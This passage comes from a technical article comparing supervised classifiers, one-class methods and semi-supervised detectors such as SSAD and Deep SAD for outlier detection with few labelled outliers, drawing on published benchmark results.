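where training sets the weights $W$, $b$, $v$ and $c$. The output $q(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is an outlier, and $f(x)$ is the same estimate expressed as log-odds. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\, y_i \ln q(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-q(x_i)\big) \Big]$$

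where $y_i$ is 1 for outliers and 0 for inliers. An outlier that gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.1 to the sum, and one that gets 0.01 adds 4.6.

Either $f$ or $q$ can serve as the outlier score, since they rank inputs in the same order. Storing $f$ is safer because, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $q$ rounds to exactly 1 once $f$ exceeds about 17, so the most extreme outliers all tie.

With 768 features and 64 hidden units, the classifier has 49,281 weights. Without the hidden layer, it becomes logistic regression, which has 769. With that many features, even logistic regression can almost always separate 10 outliers from 1,000 inliers, including when the labels are assigned at random. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that the detector works, so the builder has to hold out some outliers for testing. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduces overfitting,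 as does stopping training when the loss on held-out data begins to rise.

Logistic regression is still a sensible first model. A hidden layer is needed when outliers lie between inliers, as when a stuck sensor gives readings clustered around zero. Logistic regression on the raw reading can't flag the middle of a range and accept both ends, but a network with two hidden units can, because $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ is the distance from zero.

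### Class imbalance

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 inliers and 10 outliers. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$ to zero gives $\sum_i q(x_i) = \sum_i y_i = 10$, so the average output on the training data must be 10/1,010, or about 1%. In log-odds, the earlier formula for the ideal classifier becomes

$$f(x) = \ln\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} + \ln\frac{n_{out}}{n_{in}}$$

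where $n_{out}$ and $n_{in}$ are the numbers of outliers and inliers. The imbalance lowers the log-odds of every input by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. An input with ten times the density among outliers would get a probability of 91% from a balanced training set, but here it gets 9%.

Adding 4.6 to $f$ undoes the shift. If the builder expects a share $\pi$ of inputs in use to be outliers, adding $\ln(n_{in}/n_{out}) + \ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ instead gives the right log-odds for that share. Either way, every input's score changes by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

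Some of the argument against classifiers depends on this shift. In *One-Class versus Binary Classification* (2012), Bellinger, Sharma and Japkowicz gradually removed outliers from two artificial and seven real training sets. All the classifiers got worse, and on the artificial data the fully connected network's performance fell most sharply. Performance was measured by the g-mean, the square root of the product of the accuracies on inliers and outliers. A classifier that flags nothing has a g-mean of zero, even if it ranks every outlier above every inlier. The classifiers used default settings, so a better threshold would probably have prevented some of the decline.

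Reweighting removes the shift during training. If each outlier's loss counts 100 times, the formula above contains $100\,n_{out}$ in place of $n_{out}$, and the last term becomes zero. Oversampling, which puts 100 copies of each outlier in the training set, produces the same loss. Undersampling also balances the classes, by keeping only 10 of the 1,000 inliers, but it loses most of the information about the inliers.

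With unlimited data, all of these methods would only shift $f$. With limited data they can also change the ranking, because a network that can't fit every example will fit the inliers less well in order to fit the heavily weighted outliers. If the network can separate the training data perfectly, the loss can approach zero whatever the weights are, so the weights tend to matter less as training continues.

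SMOTE, another common method, creates new outliers between existing ones:

$$x_{new} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad u \text{ uniform on } [0,1]$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the outliers nearest to $x_i$. Interpolating between them assumes that the points between two outliers are also outliers. If the known types lie at −4 and 4 and the inliers at 0, the midpoint between the types is an inlier. Choosing near neighbours normally prevents such pairs, but with four outliers and three neighbours each, every pair is allowed. The builder should set the test data aside before resampling by any method. Otherwise copies of one outlier can end up in both the training and test sets and make the detector look better than it is.

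None of these methods adds information about outliers. Ten examples fix the boundary poorly whether they come with 1,000 inliers or 100,000.

### Regions without training data

The loss depends on the classifier's output at the training examples and nowhere else. Suppose the representation has two features, with inliers centred on (0, 0) and an equal number of known outliers centred on (4, 0), all with variance 1. The ideal log-odds are $f_A = 4z_1 - 8$. Now take a second network with one more hidden unit:

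$$f_B = 4z_1 - 8 + 100\max(0,\, z_2 - 5)$$

In a training set of 1,000 examples, the chance that any example has a second feature above 5 is about 0.03%, so the two networks almost certainly have the same training loss. But for a novel outlier at (0, 50), network A gives log-odds of −8, which is an outlier probability of 0.03%, while network B gives log-odds of 4,492, which is a probability of almost 100%.

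Ordinary training tends to produce networks like A. A hidden unit that stays at zero for every training example receives no gradient, so training never adjusts it to flag anything, and weight decay shrinks its weights. The classifier therefore ignores any feature that doesn't help separate the known outliers from the inliers, however extreme its value. It does even worse on outliers that lie on the opposite side of the inliers from the known ones, like the input at −4 in the earlier example.

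A network of this kind rarely outputs a value near 50% on unfamiliar inputs. Far enough from the training data, its log-odds are linear in every direction, so its output usually approaches 0% or 100% as inputs get further away. A new type of outlier can therefore get a lower outlier score than a typical inlier, and the builder can't find such misses by reviewing the inputs that scored near 50%.

*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows this for photographs of metal nuts. It plots the scores of DevNet, a network trained to push labelled outliers' scores far above the rest. DevNet gave high scores to the known types and almost zero to novel ones, even those nearby. Like cross-entropy, its loss constrains the score only at training examples. GANomaly, which learns to reconstruct inliers, detected both known and novel types but raised many false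 alarms. The plot covers one small dataset, though the same benchmark has broader tests of novel types, described below.

### How many outliers a classifier needs

*Sampling a Longer Life* (Bellinger, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct comparison of classifiers and one-class methods as outliers become scarce. It used 4 artificial and 14 benchmark datasets, kept all the inliers, and shrank the outlier class in 20 steps to four examples. The classifiers were a fully connected network, naive Bayes, nearest neighbour, a decision tree and an SVM, with and without resampling. The one-class methods were an autoencoder, a one-class SVM and the Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the g-mean of the best classifier and the best one-class method on six of the benchmark datasets.

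| Dataset | Classifier, all outliers | Classifier, 4 outliers | Resampled classifier, 4 outliers | One-class method | Outliers left when the resampled classifier falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft pump | 0.997 | 0.384 | 0.852 | 0.578 | never |
| Sonar | 0.721 | 0.418 | 0.656 | 0.543 | never |
| Alphabets | 0.972 | 0.081 | 0.524 | 0.707 | 9 |
| Biomed | 0.866 | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.863 | 6 |
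| Ionosphere | 0.846 | 0.659 | 0.687 | 0.846 | 16 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.680 | 0.379 | 0.413 | 0.650 | 39 |

With four outliers, the one-class method won on 11 of the 14 datasets. On those 11, the resampled classifier fell behind once the number of outliers dropped to between 4 and 39, depending on the dataset. Without resampling, classifiers fell behind at much higher counts, such as 146 on Alphabets. The default threshold probably again caused much of that gap, so a builder who sets the threshold separately may gain less from resampling than the table suggests.

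Bellinger and colleagues' comparison also gives the classifiers an advantage, because it matches the best of about 45 combinations of classifier and resampling method, as measured on the test data, against the best of only three one-class methods.

Bellinger and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the number of clusters in the in-distribution data. A one-class method has to outline every cluster, which the Mahalanobis distance can't do, whereas a classifier needs a boundary only where inliers and outliers meet. The results on artificial data fit this explanation. When the inliers formed several clusters that overlapped with the outliers, the resampled classifier still did better than the one-class methods, even with four outliers.

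The benchmark data fit that explanation less well. The classifier won on Delft pump, which has several clusters, but the one-class method won with four outliers on Alphabets, Heart and Forest, which also have several. The classifier's other two wins were on Sonar and Diabetes, which each have a single cluster. The one-class methods also didn't include a nearest-neighbour detector or a mixture model, both of which cope well with clusters. A builder with clustered data should probably try one of these before concluding that a classifier is necessary.

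Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) got a similar result with simulated factory faults in *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*. They placed healthy products in three clusters and spread the faulty ones over a sphere, then trained 14 detectors on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 0.05% to 20% were faulty. With fewer than 20 faulty examples, nearest-neighbour methods that ignore the labels did best. Classifiers such as an SVM and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, improved greatly at around 30 to 50 faulty examples. Extra healthy examples made little difference in most cases, so the number of faulty examples mattered far more than their proportion.

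Large benchmarks usually report the share of outliers with labels instead of their number. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) set this convention in *ADBench*, which tested 30 methods on 57 tabular datasets. They labelled between 1% and 100% of the training outliers and left the rest unlabelled among the inliers. With 1% labelled, supervised methods had a median AUROC of 60.8%, compared with 75.6% for semi-supervised methods. With 5% labelled, the medians were 72.7% and 81.0%. Most supervised methods needed labels for 10% of the outliers to beat the best method that used no labels.

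A classifier trained this way has to treat the unlabelled outliers as inliers. That does less damage than one might expect. If the labelled outliers are a random sample containing a share $\gamma$ of all outliers, then

$$P(\text{labelled outlier} \mid x) = \gamma\, P(\text{outlier} \mid x)$$

so the ideal classifier still ranks inputs correctly. The larger problem is how few labels there are. According to the dataset sizes in *ICLAD* (2026), the breast cancer data in ADBench contain 239 outliers and the "campaign" data 4,640. Han and colleagues trained on 70% of each dataset, so a 1% share means about 2 labelled outliers in one case and 32 in the other. An average over such different cases tells a builder with 30 outliers very little.

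A more recent benchmark by Yao and colleagues compares 36 methods on 61 datasets, many from ADBench. The table gives AUPR with 1% and 100% of the training outliers labelled. TabM is an efficient ensemble of fully connected networks, which makes it the closest match to the classifier described above. The image and text datasets consist of feature vectors from pre-trained networks.

| Method | Tables, 1% | Tables, 100% | Images, 1% | Images, 100% | Texts, 1% | Texts, 100% |
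|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabM | 0.468 | 0.830 | 0.461 | 0.762 | 0.278 | 0.552 |
| CatBoost | 0.521 | 0.883 | 0.448 | 0.802 | 0.143 | 0.686 |
| DevNet | 0.555 | 0.722 | 0.459 | 0.798 | 0.272 | 0.705 |
| Deep SAD | 0.379 | 0.813 | 0.268 | 0.826 | 0.105 | 0.726 |
| Median method without labels | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.093 | 0.093 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that specialised methods such as DevNet and Deep SAD are worthwhile only when labels are extremely scarce, and that general classifiers soon overtake them. This holds for tabular data, where CatBoost led once at least 10% of outliers were labelled. Their results on image and text features suggest the opposite. TabM, a general classifier, was the best of the 16 methods compared on texts with 1% of outliers labelled, but when every outlier was labelled, specialised methods took the first four places on images and the first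 six on texts. All methods ran with default settings, so tuning might change the order.

The strongest newcomers are tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and LimiX. These networks are pre-trained on many tables. They take the whole labelled training set as part of their input and classify new rows without further training. With five labelled outliers per table, LimiX had an AUPR of 0.641, compared with 0.578 for PReNet, a specialised method. The foundation models' advantage shrank as the number of features grew, so they are more likely to work well on a table of sensor readings than on image features.

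Two other models of this kind outperformed other methods at different shares of labelled outliers. A version of *FlexTab* (2026) trained for outlier detection led when 1% of outliers were labelled and fell slightly behind as the share approached 100%. *ICLAD* only matched DevNet and PReNet at 1%, but outperformed them once the share reached 10%.

Yao and colleagues found that mislabelling inliers as outliers generally does more harm than the reverse. This makes sense because one wrong label among ten outliers corrupts a tenth of that class. TabM was among the methods most sensitive to wrong labels, and automatically removing suspect labels raised its AUPR by about 8 points. If there are only a few dozen outliers, a person can check all of their labels.

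### How varied the outliers must be

In all the numerical comparisons above, the test outliers were of the same types as the training outliers, so the classifier's task was easier than it may be in use.

A known fault at an unfamiliar severity is a mild departure from this. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough for the Detection and Diagnosis of Intermediate-Severity Faults?*, used data from a water-cooled chiller with six kinds of fault, each at four levels of severity. They trained classifiers on normal data and the most severe level of all six faults, then tested them on the three milder levels. A second test treated highly rated white wines as normal, the worst-rated as severe faults, and those in between as milder faults.

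On the wines, the classifiers' detection rates were at least 0.2 higher than those of a one-class SVM and an autoencoder at every level. On the chiller, the classifiers detected far more faults than the autoencoder at the three higher levels, but at the mildest level both detected about half. Jin and colleagues used the severe faults to choose the one-class models' settings, so those models also had some help from the labels.

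Training on severe faults helps a classifier detect milder ones because it learns which feature matters. Suppose there are 16 independent features, as many as in the chiller data, and inliers follow N(0,1) in each. A severe fault shifts the mean of one feature to 4, and a milder fault shifts it to 2. At a false positive rate of 5%, a classifier that has learned which feature matters flags values of that feature above 1.64 and catches 64% of the milder faults. A detector based on distance from the centre catches about 17% because it has to allow for variation in all 16 features.

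The threshold matters here too, because milder faults lie between the severe ones and normal operation. A boundary halfway between the two training classes therefore misses many of them. In the example, a cutoff of 2 would catch only 50% of the milder faults. Jin and colleagues set the threshold from the scores of normal training data instead of accepting the most probable class. For large random forests, this raised detection of the milder faults by about 15 percentage points on the chiller and 35 on the wines.

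Outliers of entirely new types are a harder test. Hempstalk and Frank (2008), in *Discriminating Against New Classes*, studied when a classifier outperforms a one-class model on a class that neither was trained on. They mainly found that classifiers become preferable once enough outlier classes are available for training. Hempstalk's (2009) thesis, *Continuous Typist Verification using Machine Learning*, describes the experiment, which covered 26 datasets with at least three classes each. One class served as the inliers, another appeared only in the test, and the remaining classes were the training outliers. Every class was used in each role.

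The classifier was naive Bayes, which fits a simple distribution to each class, and the one-class model fitted the same kind of distribution to the inliers alone. The classifier had the higher AUROC on 15 datasets and the one-class model on 11. Which did better depended mostly on the number of classes. The classifier did better on 11 of the 13 datasets with at least ten classes, but on only 4 of the 13 with fewer. On the iris data, which has three species, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.990 when the outlier species in the test was also in training and 0.671 when it was not. The one-class model had an AUROC of 0.977.

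Hempstalk then removed outlier classes one at a time from datasets on which the classifier had outperformed the one-class model. The one-class model began to do better with 15 outlier classes left on a set of hearing disorders, 7 on soybean diseases, and 4 on one set of handwritten digits. On printed letters, the classifier stayed ahead until only one outlier class remained. The number of outlier types needed therefore depends on how well the known types surround the inliers. Removing a class also removed its examples, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

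A fully connected network may need more varied outliers than these results suggest. Naive Bayes fits one broad distribution to all the merged outliers, and this distribution spreads into the gaps between the known types. A network has nothing comparable to guide it in those gaps. The finding about merging outlier types probably does apply to networks. For novel outliers, merging all the known types into one class worked better than keeping them separate on 17 datasets and worse on 3. For known types, separate classes were usually at least as good.

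Han and colleagues found another way that variety matters. They replaced the real outliers in their datasets with artificial ones of a single kind. When the outliers formed clusters, a few labels were enough to beat every method without labels. When the outliers were scattered, either close around the inliers or across the whole range of the data, most methods that used labels did worse than the best method without them. Knowing where one scattered outlier lies helps little in predicting where the next will fall. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods that used labels, since Han and colleagues picked the best method without labels for each kind of outlier after seeing the results. But someone building a detector who knows what kind of outlier to expect could make a similar choice.

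Yao and colleagues varied the share of test outliers that came from types absent in training. When the known types were far from the inliers and the novel types were close to them, DevNet and similar methods performed best if every test outlier was of a known type. With a moderate share of novel outliers, these methods fell behind CatBoost and the foundation models, which lost accuracy more slowly. GANomaly's accuracy was even steadier, but it seldom beat methods that use no labels. Collecting only obvious outliers therefore seems to prepare a detector poorly for subtle ones.

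Some outliers stay within known types. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, consider supervised detection suitable for medical anomalies whose origin is well understood. Fraud is the opposite case because its methods keep changing.

A detector's builder who has recorded the type of each labelled outlier can estimate how often new types will appear. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next outlier belongs to an unseen type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of outliers. If 6 of 40 labelled outliers are the only examples of their type, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%. This assumes that the 40 are a random sample from a process that isn't changing, so the estimate will be too low if staff recorded only the outliers that were easy to notice.

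If a share $s$ of future outliers are novel, the detector's overall recall is

$$(1-s)\,R_{known} + s\,R_{novel}$$

Suppose that, at the same false positive rate, a classifier catches 95% of outliers of known types and 20% of outliers of novel types, while a one-class method catches 80% of both. The classifier catches more outliers overall as long as fewer than 20% of them are novel. It catches 84% if 15% are novel, and 65% if 40% are. Leaving each known type out of training in turn and testing the classifier on it gives a rough estimate of $R_{novel}$, the fraction of novel outliers the classifier catches.

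## Semi-supervised detectors that use a few labelled outliers

Semi-supervised detectors are designed to combine the strengths of classifiers and one-class methods. They start from a description of the in-distribution data and use the labels to correct its errors.

### Keeping outliers outside the sphere

Tax and Duin also gave SVDD, their method of enclosing the inliers in a small sphere, a way to use labelled outliers, which they call negative examples. Each labelled outlier $\tilde x_j$ has to lie outside the sphere, and the objective includes a penalty for any that doesn't:

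$$\min_{R,c,\xi,\tilde\xi}\; R^2 + C_1\sum_i \xi_i + C_2\sum_j \tilde\xi_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2 \le R^2+\xi_i, \quad \|\phi(\tilde x_j)-c\|^2 \ge R^2-\tilde\xi_j, \quad \xi_i,\tilde\xi_j \ge 0$$

Here $C_1$ is the price of leaving an inlier outside and $C_2$ the price of letting an outlier in. With a Gaussian kernel, the detector measures how normal an input is by

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x_i,x) - \sum_j \beta_j\,k(\tilde x_j,x)$$

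and flags $x$ when this total is too low. The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ are never negative, so similarity to an inlier counts in an input's favour and similarity to a labelled outlier counts against it. Both effects are local, because the kernel falls to almost zero with distance. An input far from all the training data therefore gets a total near zero, and the detector flags it whether or not it resembles a known outlier. A plain classifier has no such default.

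The same local effect can cut a hole in the middle of the accepted region, which is needed to reject the stuck sensor's readings near zero. But the kernel must then be about as narrow as the cluster of stuck readings, which may be too narrow for the healthy readings.

The outlier constraint also makes the problem non-convex, and so harder to solve. The centre can lie on either side of an outlier, but a centre halfway between those two positions may land on the outlier itself. Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014), in *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, point out that solving the dual problem may therefore give the wrong answer. They derive an equivalent convex problem for kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, such as the Gaussian.

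### Starting from a one-class model

Görnitz and colleagues mainly argue that labels should refine a model of normal data rather than replace it. Most semi-supervised methods of the time started from a classifier and added unlabelled data, on the assumption that examples in the same cluster share a label. That assumption gives no way to label a cluster that first appears after training.

They demonstrated the problem with artificial two-dimensional data. The training data had two clusters of inliers and one of outliers, and the test data had two more clusters of outliers. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 1%, averaged over 25 runs. SVDD without labels reached about 40%. An ordinary SVM classifier and a semi-supervised classifier both did worse, however many labels they had. When the test outliers came only from the cluster seen in training, both classifiers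 clearly beat SVDD.

Their own method, SSAD, keeps the sphere and uses labelled inliers as well as labelled outliers:

$$\min_{R,\gamma,c,\xi,\xi^*}\; R^2 - \kappa\gamma + \eta_u\sum_{i}\xi_i + \eta_l\sum_{j}\xi^*_j$$

Unlabelled examples should lie inside the sphere, as in SVDD. A labelled inlier should have a squared distance from the centre of at most $R^2-\gamma$, and a labelled outlier at least $R^2+\gamma$. The slack variables $\xi_i$ and $\xi^*_j$ measure violations, $\eta_u$ and $\eta_l$ set how heavily they are penalised, and $\kappa$ sets the weight given to a wide margin $\gamma$. On the artificial data, SSAD beat all the other methods and came close to its best result with 15% of the examples labelled. SVDD with negative examples also beat the classifiers but needed more labels, because it can't use labelled inliers.

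A second experiment used web traffic that a research institute had recorded over ten days. Each training set had 966 normal connections and 34 attacks, and no class of attack appeared in both training and testing. Every method detected these attacks equally well. Görnitz and colleagues then disguised the attacks by adding common web headers. SVDD's score fell to 70% on the same restricted measure, and using negative examples raised it by only about 5 points. SSAD was clearly better with 5% of the connections labelled and almost perfect with 15%.

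These labels were mostly of inliers, since a random 5% of 1,000 connections is 50, of which only one or two would be attacks. Confirming that ordinary-looking connections are normal seems to have helped a lot, and such labels are usually easier to collect than labels of attacks. The test was also easier than it sounds, because the new attacks were disguised in the same way as the ones in training.

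Görnitz and colleagues further reduced the labelling needed by choosing connections that were close to the sphere's boundary and had few known inliers among their nearest neighbours. SSAD then needed labels for only 3% of the data, or about 30 connections, to separate the two groups almost perfectly.

### The Deep SAD objective

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* applies the same principle to neural networks. Its method, Deep SAD, extends Deep SVDD, which trains a network $\phi$ to map inliers close to a fixed centre $c$. With $n$ unlabelled examples $x_i$ and $m$ labelled examples $\tilde x_j$, the objective is

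$$\min_W\; \frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^n \|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\|\phi(\tilde x_j;W)-c\|^2\big)^{\tilde y_j} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

The first term pulls unlabelled examples towards the centre, on the assumption that most of them are inliers. In the second term, $\tilde y_j$ is $+1$ for a labelled inlier and $-1$ for a labelled outlier. Labelled inliers therefore add their squared distance to the loss, just as unlabelled examples do, and labelled outliers add the inverse of theirs. The constant $\eta$ weights labelled examples relative to unlabelled ones. The third term penalises large weights. Without labels, the second term disappears and Deep SAD becomes Deep SVDD.

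The table shows what one example adds to the sum when $\eta$ is 1. The last column shows an alternative that the researchers tried and rejected.

| Squared distance from the centre | Inlier | Outlier, inverse distance | Outlier, negative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | −10 |

The inverse loss has slope $-1/d^2$ at squared distance $d$ from the centre, which is −100 at $d = 0.1$ and −0.01 at $d = 10$. Training therefore pushes an outlier strongly away from the centre if it looks like an inlier, but has little effect on one that is already far away.

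The negative squared distance has a slope of −1 everywhere, so moving an outlier further away lowers the loss at the same rate however far out it already is. If 1,000 inliers each have a squared distance of 1, they add 1,000 to the loss. A single outlier at a squared distance of 1,001 outweighs all of them, and the loss has no lower limit. Training with this loss diverged. The inverse loss can't fall below zero, so moving an outlier from a squared distance of 10 to infinity lowers it by only 0.1, and the inliers still matter.

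The outlier term also allows outliers to be far from the centre in different directions, so a truck and a page of text need not be mapped close together. It discourages the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD, where the network maps every input to the centre. The implementation adds about $10^{-6}$ to the squared distance to avoid division by zero, so an outlier exactly at the centre would have a loss of about a million. The researchers still left out bias terms, which is sensible when there are only a few labels.

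Deep SAD has few settings that need careful tuning. Its results changed little when $\eta$ varied from 0.01 to 100. They improved as the network's output grew from 16 to 512 dimensions, then levelled off. The centre is chosen as in Deep SVDD, but without the labelled outliers.

### Three tests of Deep SAD

All three tests used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. One of the ten classes served as the inliers and the other nine as outliers.

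In the first test, the labelled outliers came from only one class, so eight of the nine outlier classes in the test were new. Pairing each of the ten possible inlier classes with each of the nine possible labelled outlier classes gave 90 runs for each proportion of labelled examples. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent. The classifier used the same kind of network as Deep SAD and treated unlabelled examples as inliers.

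| Dataset | Method | No labels | 1% labelled | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep SAD | 92.8 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | Classifier | – | 92.8 | 94.5 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Deep SAD | 89.2 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Classifier | – | 74.4 | 76.8 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep SAD | 60.9 | 72.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 81.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifier | – | 55.6 | 63.5 | 67.7 | 80.5 |

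The classifier did worst on CIFAR-10 with 1% labelled (about 50 outliers), where its AUROC was 55.6%. A detector that ranked the known type perfectly and the eight novel types at random would have the same AUROC, (100 + 8 × 50)/9. With 20% labelled (1,250 outliers), the classifier nearly caught up, even though the labelled outliers were still all of one type. On Fashion-MNIST it stayed about ten points behind.

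Labels raised Deep SAD's AUROC by 21 points on CIFAR-10 but only about 2 on Fashion-MNIST. There, a one-class SVM without any labels reached 92.8% and beat Deep SAD at every share of labelled outliers, though the researchers had given the SVM an advantage by tuning it on part of the test data. On CIFAR-10, even Deep SAD's best result was well below the 92.5% that Sohn and colleagues reached without labelled outliers, though they used a larger network. Someone with poor features and a few labels should probably work on the features first.

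The second test added unnoticed outliers from all nine types to the unlabelled data, and kept 5% labelled outliers of one type. Those labels can't do much about hidden outliers of the other eight types. Every method got worse as contamination rose from zero to 20%. Deep SAD fell from 96.7% to 86.6% on MNIST, from 90.5% to 74.8% on Fashion-MNIST and from 77.9% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10. The researchers call it the most robust method, especially on CIFAR-10, where it stayed ahead. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the one-class SVM fell only from 92.8% to 86.3%.

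The third test varied the number of known types from one to five, with 5% labelled outliers and 10% contamination, and averaged 100 runs for each number.

| Dataset | One-class SVM, no labels | Deep SAD, 1 type | Deep SAD, 5 types | Classifier, 1 type | Classifier, 5 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.8 | 91.2 | 97.3 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.5 | 78.2 | 87.3 | 56.7 | 75.3 |
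| CIFAR-10 | 60.8 | 71.8 | 80.4 | 60.6 | 60.9 |

The classifier caught up on MNIST when it had five types of labelled outliers, but on CIFAR-10 the four additional types barely improved it. The researchers suspect that labelling 5% of the data is not enough for a classifier to learn from such varied photographs, and the first test supports this explanation.

Deep networks had no advantage on six small tabular datasets of medical, satellite and other data, with 1% labelled outliers. SSAD on the raw features matched or beat Deep SAD on five of them. The smallest dataset, on heart arrhythmia, had only two or three labelled outliers. On this dataset, SSAD had an AUROC of 86.7%, Deep SAD 75.9% and the classifier 39.2%, which is worse than guessing. But a one-class SVM with no labels reached 84.5%, so the labels added only about 2 points even for the best method.

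### When labels make detection worse

These averages don't show the results for individual types of outlier. Ye and colleagues tested six models, from two families, on each type separately. In the first family, Deep SVDD trains without outliers, while Deep SAD and a "hypersphere classifier" add labelled outliers to the same kind of model. The second family is an autoencoder and two versions of it that also use labelled outliers. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, satellite images of soil, and records of radio signals on mobile-phone frequencies. They set each model's threshold for a 5% false positive rate and measured recall.

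The radio data contain two narrowband and two wideband kinds of misuse. Training Deep SAD with 2,000 examples of one narrowband kind raised recall on that kind from 3% to 99%, and on the other from 2% to 93%. Recall on the two wideband kinds fell from 99% to 38% and from 99% to 50%. The paper describes both drops as "over 50%", but the second is 49 percentage points. The autoencoders' recall on these two kinds fell by 35 to 42 points.

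The Fashion-MNIST results show more clearly when labels hurt detection. The inliers were tops, and the labelled outliers were either shirts, which look like tops, or sneakers, which don't. The table gives recall in percent for Deep SVDD, which uses no labels, and for Deep SAD with three sets of labels.

| Type of outlier in the test | No labels | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
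| Shirt | 9 | 71 | 11 | 69 |
| Pullover | 13 | 90 | 13 | 90 |
| Coat | 14 | 92 | 13 | 91 |
| Dress | 17 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Bag | 49 | 38 | 80 | 63 |
| Trousers | 32 | 7 | 31 | 5 |
| Boot | 92 | 29 | 100 | 95 |
| Sandal | 30 | 26 | 99 | 92 |
| Sneaker | 55 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 35 | 43 | 51 | 70 |

Labelled shirts improved detection of similar clothes but made detection of boots, sneakers and trousers much worse. Labelled sneakers improved detection of footwear and bags and left the rest almost unchanged. The pattern was similar in the other datasets. Labels from the distant wideband misuse had little effect on any kind of misuse, and labels from a distant type of soil raised Deep SAD's recall on all five types. But distant labels sometimes did harm. With sneakers as the labelled outliers, the hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11%.

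Ye and colleagues suggest that outliers similar to the inliers cause larger changes to the scores. One reason is that the Deep SAD loss penalises labelled outliers by their inverse distance from the centre. A sneaker is probably far from the centre before training with labels, so its penalty is small and the network changes little. A shirt starts close to the centre, where the loss pushes it away most strongly. The network has to magnify whatever features separate shirts from tops, which also magnifies the ordinary variation among tops in those features. The threshold then has to rise to keep the false positive rate at 5%, and outliers that differ in other features fall below it.

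Training on labelled outliers of one type can make a detector worse at catching another type, as an example with two features shows. Suppose inliers follow N(0,1) in both features, and the outlier score is the sum of the squared features. At a 5% false positive rate, the threshold is 6.0. If outliers have the same spread as the inliers, the detector catches 42% of those centred on (2, 0) and 96% of those centred on (0, 4). Suppose that training with labels of the first type then leads the network to give the first squared feature ten times the weight. The threshold rises to 39.5 at the same false positive rate. Recall rises to 52% on the first type but falls to 16% on the second, even though the second type's scores have not decreased.

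### Whether to use labels whenever they exist

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* ends by recommending that a semi-supervised method always be preferred when some labels are available. The results of Ye and colleagues don't contradict the paper's experiments, which average over all types. In the table above, labelled shirts also raise mean recall, from 35% to 43%, even though recall falls on five of the nine types. Most of that gain comes from the shirts themselves, since the mean over the eight novel types rises only from 38% to 40%.

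The advice to use labelled outliers is reasonable for someone who cares about average performance and expects many outliers to resemble the labelled ones. It is poor if missing one particular type would be a disaster, because training on the labels may ruin detection of a type that the one-class method caught easily.

In the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, Deep SAD did worse on image features than the median method that used no labels when 1% of the outliers were labelled, but came first when all of them were. The unlabelled outliers stayed among the supposed inliers, so at 1% Deep SAD was pulling 99% of the training outliers towards its centre. Labelling more outliers both adds information and reduces contamination, and the benchmark can't separate the two effects.

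*RoSAS* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tries to limit the damage from hidden outliers by blending labelled outliers with unlabelled examples and giving each blend a target score between those of the examples in it. An unnoticed outlier has less influence because it is usually mixed with correctly labelled examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues report an AUPR 20% to 30% higher than competing methods on 11 datasets. In the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, however, RoSAS had an AUPR of 0.378 on tables with 1% labelled, practically the same as Deep SAD's 0.379. The benchmark used default settings, and RoSAS might do better with tuning.

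Deep SAD performed better with coarse labels. Surveillance footage often has only one label per video, even though the incident lasts a few seconds. Yao and colleagues gave every segment its video's label and trained ordinary detectors on the labelled segments. Deep SAD had the highest AUPR of 13 methods, 0.453, slightly above the 0.441 of the best method designed for coarse labels.

Someone building a detector with a few labelled outliers can take three precautions. The first is to include some outliers that are obviously different from the inliers. When half the labelled outliers were shirts and half were sneakers, Deep SAD kept nearly all the gains from both, and mean recall reached 70%. Even when only 10% were sneakers, recall on boots was 87%, compared with 29% when all were shirts. Deep SAD still detected trousers poorly with every mixture, probably because they resemble neither shirts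 nor sneakers.

The second is to run the one-class detector alongside the semi-supervised one and flag an input if either detector flags it. If each has a false positive rate of 2.5%, their combined rate can't exceed 5%. On the radio data, one detector would cover the wideband misuse and the other the narrowband, though recall would be somewhat lower than if each ran at 5%.

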